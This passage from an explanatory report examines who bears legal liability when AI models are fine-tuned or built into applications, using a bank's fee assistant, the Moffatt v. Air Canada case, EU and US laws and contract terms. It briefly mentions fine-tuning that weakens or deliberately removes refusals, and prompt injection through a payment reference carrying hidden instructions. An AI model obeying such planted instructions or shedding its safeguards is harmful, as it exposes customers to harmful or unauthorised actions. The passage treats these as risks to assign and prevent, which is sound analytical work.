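The modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a car with new brakes and an old engine, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so it may be difficult to say which parts the developer did not affect. The directive gives claimants some help with such problems by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, presume that a product was defective.

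The directive would give little help to most of the bank's customers. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a customer who pays a fee because of a wrong answer would need to rely on another law.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024, concerned a loss of that kind. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot had linked to another page on the site that ruled this out.

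The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to trust one page over another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

An outdated fee schedule in the bank's document store could lead to the same kind of claim. But the decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also leaves open whether the company that supplied the software should share the cost. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot was probably not built on a modern language model, but that hardly matters because the tribunal's reasoning depends on who published the answer.

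### State laws in the United States

Some American states regulate the companies that train the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law is aimed at a bank that fine-tunes a small model or connects a large one to its accounts.

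Other state laws focus on the companies that use AI. Colorado's 2024 act, as passed, requires companies to assess the effects of AI that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a home, and to give people a way to appeal. It also places duties on developers, including anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system. Legislators have postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow more time for changes, so companies should check the current text.

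Utah's 2024 law on generative AI is closer to the *Moffatt* decision. Under it, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection law cannot defend itself by saying that an AI system made the statement. The Utah law is more relevant to the bank's fee assistant than either of the frontier laws.

### What contracts shift to the developer

Providers' standard terms usually leave developers with much of the risk. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 promised to defend customers against some intellectual property claims, but not those arising from fine-tuning by the customer or from combining the service with other software, the changes that turn a supplied model into an application. Williams and colleagues read such disclaimers as a sign that providers worry about downstream modifications.

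Standard terms from OpenAI and Anthropic have also generally capped claims at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the bank pays £60,000 a year, and a faulty model update costs it £500,000. Under such a cap, it could recover at most 12% of the loss. The bank's customers never signed this contract, so the cap does not limit what they can claim from the bank.

The AI Act leaves responsibility for modified models unclear, so the law firm Orrick sets out contractual approaches for providers and licensees in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). A large bank may be able to negotiate, for example by asking for advance notice of updates and the test results it needs. A small firm will probably have to accept the standard terms.

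### Whether to regulate developers directly

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compared three approaches for the EU and the UK. Their paper dates from March 2025, before the Commission published the one-third test.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Regulators can act directly against a risky modification | Burdens a very large and varied group, many of whom cannot inspect the model |
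| Make model providers manage the risk of modifications | Fewer companies to supervise | Providers cannot predict every change or control models that people download |
| Clarify liability law and issue voluntary guidance | Little new regulation | Companies can ignore guidance, and liability begins only after harm |

The first approach would be hard to carry out because there are so many developers. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Regulators would have to supervise all such companies or find a way to pick out the risky ones. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases in which a downstream modification had caused harm, though they note that harm is hard to trace to a modification.

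Rules that hold providers responsible for what others do with their models may lead them to forbid all fine-tuning or to store customers' conversations for long periods for monitoring. A company might also avoid the rules by setting up a subsidiary to modify the model.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both sides now. If governments regulate providers, they argue, the rules should require providers to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should also monitor harm from modified models and be ready to regulate some developers directly. Under their sketch, a developer would have to register, and to show that the risk remained acceptable, if it had modified a regulated model and either

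1. intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or
2. had other reasons to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk.

This would cover a company that deliberately removed refusals. It would probably not cover the bank, which only wanted a friendlier tone and may not know that its model now refuses fewer harmful requests. The word "knowingly" also gives companies a reason not to test their models. If the bank runs tests and finds that refusals have fallen sharply, it may acquire duties it could have avoided by not testing. Requiring a basic test after fine-tuning would remove that advantage, but the requirement would apply to many more companies.

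The proposal is mainly about severe risks, so it reasonably leaves out a bank's fee assistant. But other law then has to deal with most of the failures that ordinary applications are likely to have.

### Matching duties to the failure

The best argument for putting duties on providers is that one improvement can protect every application. Suppose 10,000 applications use a model, and its provider could make it much harder to attack for £2 million, or £200 per application. If each developer instead spent £5,000 on its own defence, the total would be £50 million. But the provider cannot correct the bank's fee schedule, which it has never seen.

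The case for holding the developer responsible for that kind of error is stronger than the case for holding the model provider responsible. The bank, as the developer, knows what its customers ask, chooses the documents and permissions, and is the only party that can test the finished assistant before release. It also profits from the assistant and has a relationship with the people it might harm. This argument is weaker when the provider changes the model without notice.

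*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for duties on both sides, according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Applied to the bank, this gives different answers for different failures:

| Failure | Who is best placed to prevent it | What the law or contract does now |
|---|---|---|
| An old fee schedule leads to a wrong answer | The bank | The customer can claim against the bank, depending on national law |
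| Fine-tuning on staff chats weakens refusals | The bank, by testing; also the provider if it runs the fine-tuning service | Far below the one-third test |
| A model update changes how the assistant uses tools | The provider, by giving notice; then the bank, by testing again | Provider must keep its documentation up to date; other help depends on the contract |
| A payment reference contains hidden instructions | The bank, by limiting the tools; the provider, by training the model to resist | Mostly general security and liability law |

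When two companies share a duty, each may wait for the other to act, and a customer cannot be expected to work out whether the fault was in the model's weights or in the documents connected to it. For the harms it covers, the Product Liability Directive sensibly lets the injured person recover the full amount from either responsible company, and the companies then settle the shares between themselves. The same approach would suit customers' financial losses.

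To settle those shares fairly, the companies need evidence from each other. The bank would have to keep its prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, and the provider would have to disclose which model version was running and how it had performed in tests. For high-risk systems, the written agreement under Article 25 could include these duties. For an ordinary fee assistant, the bank has to get them written into the contract before anything goes wrong.
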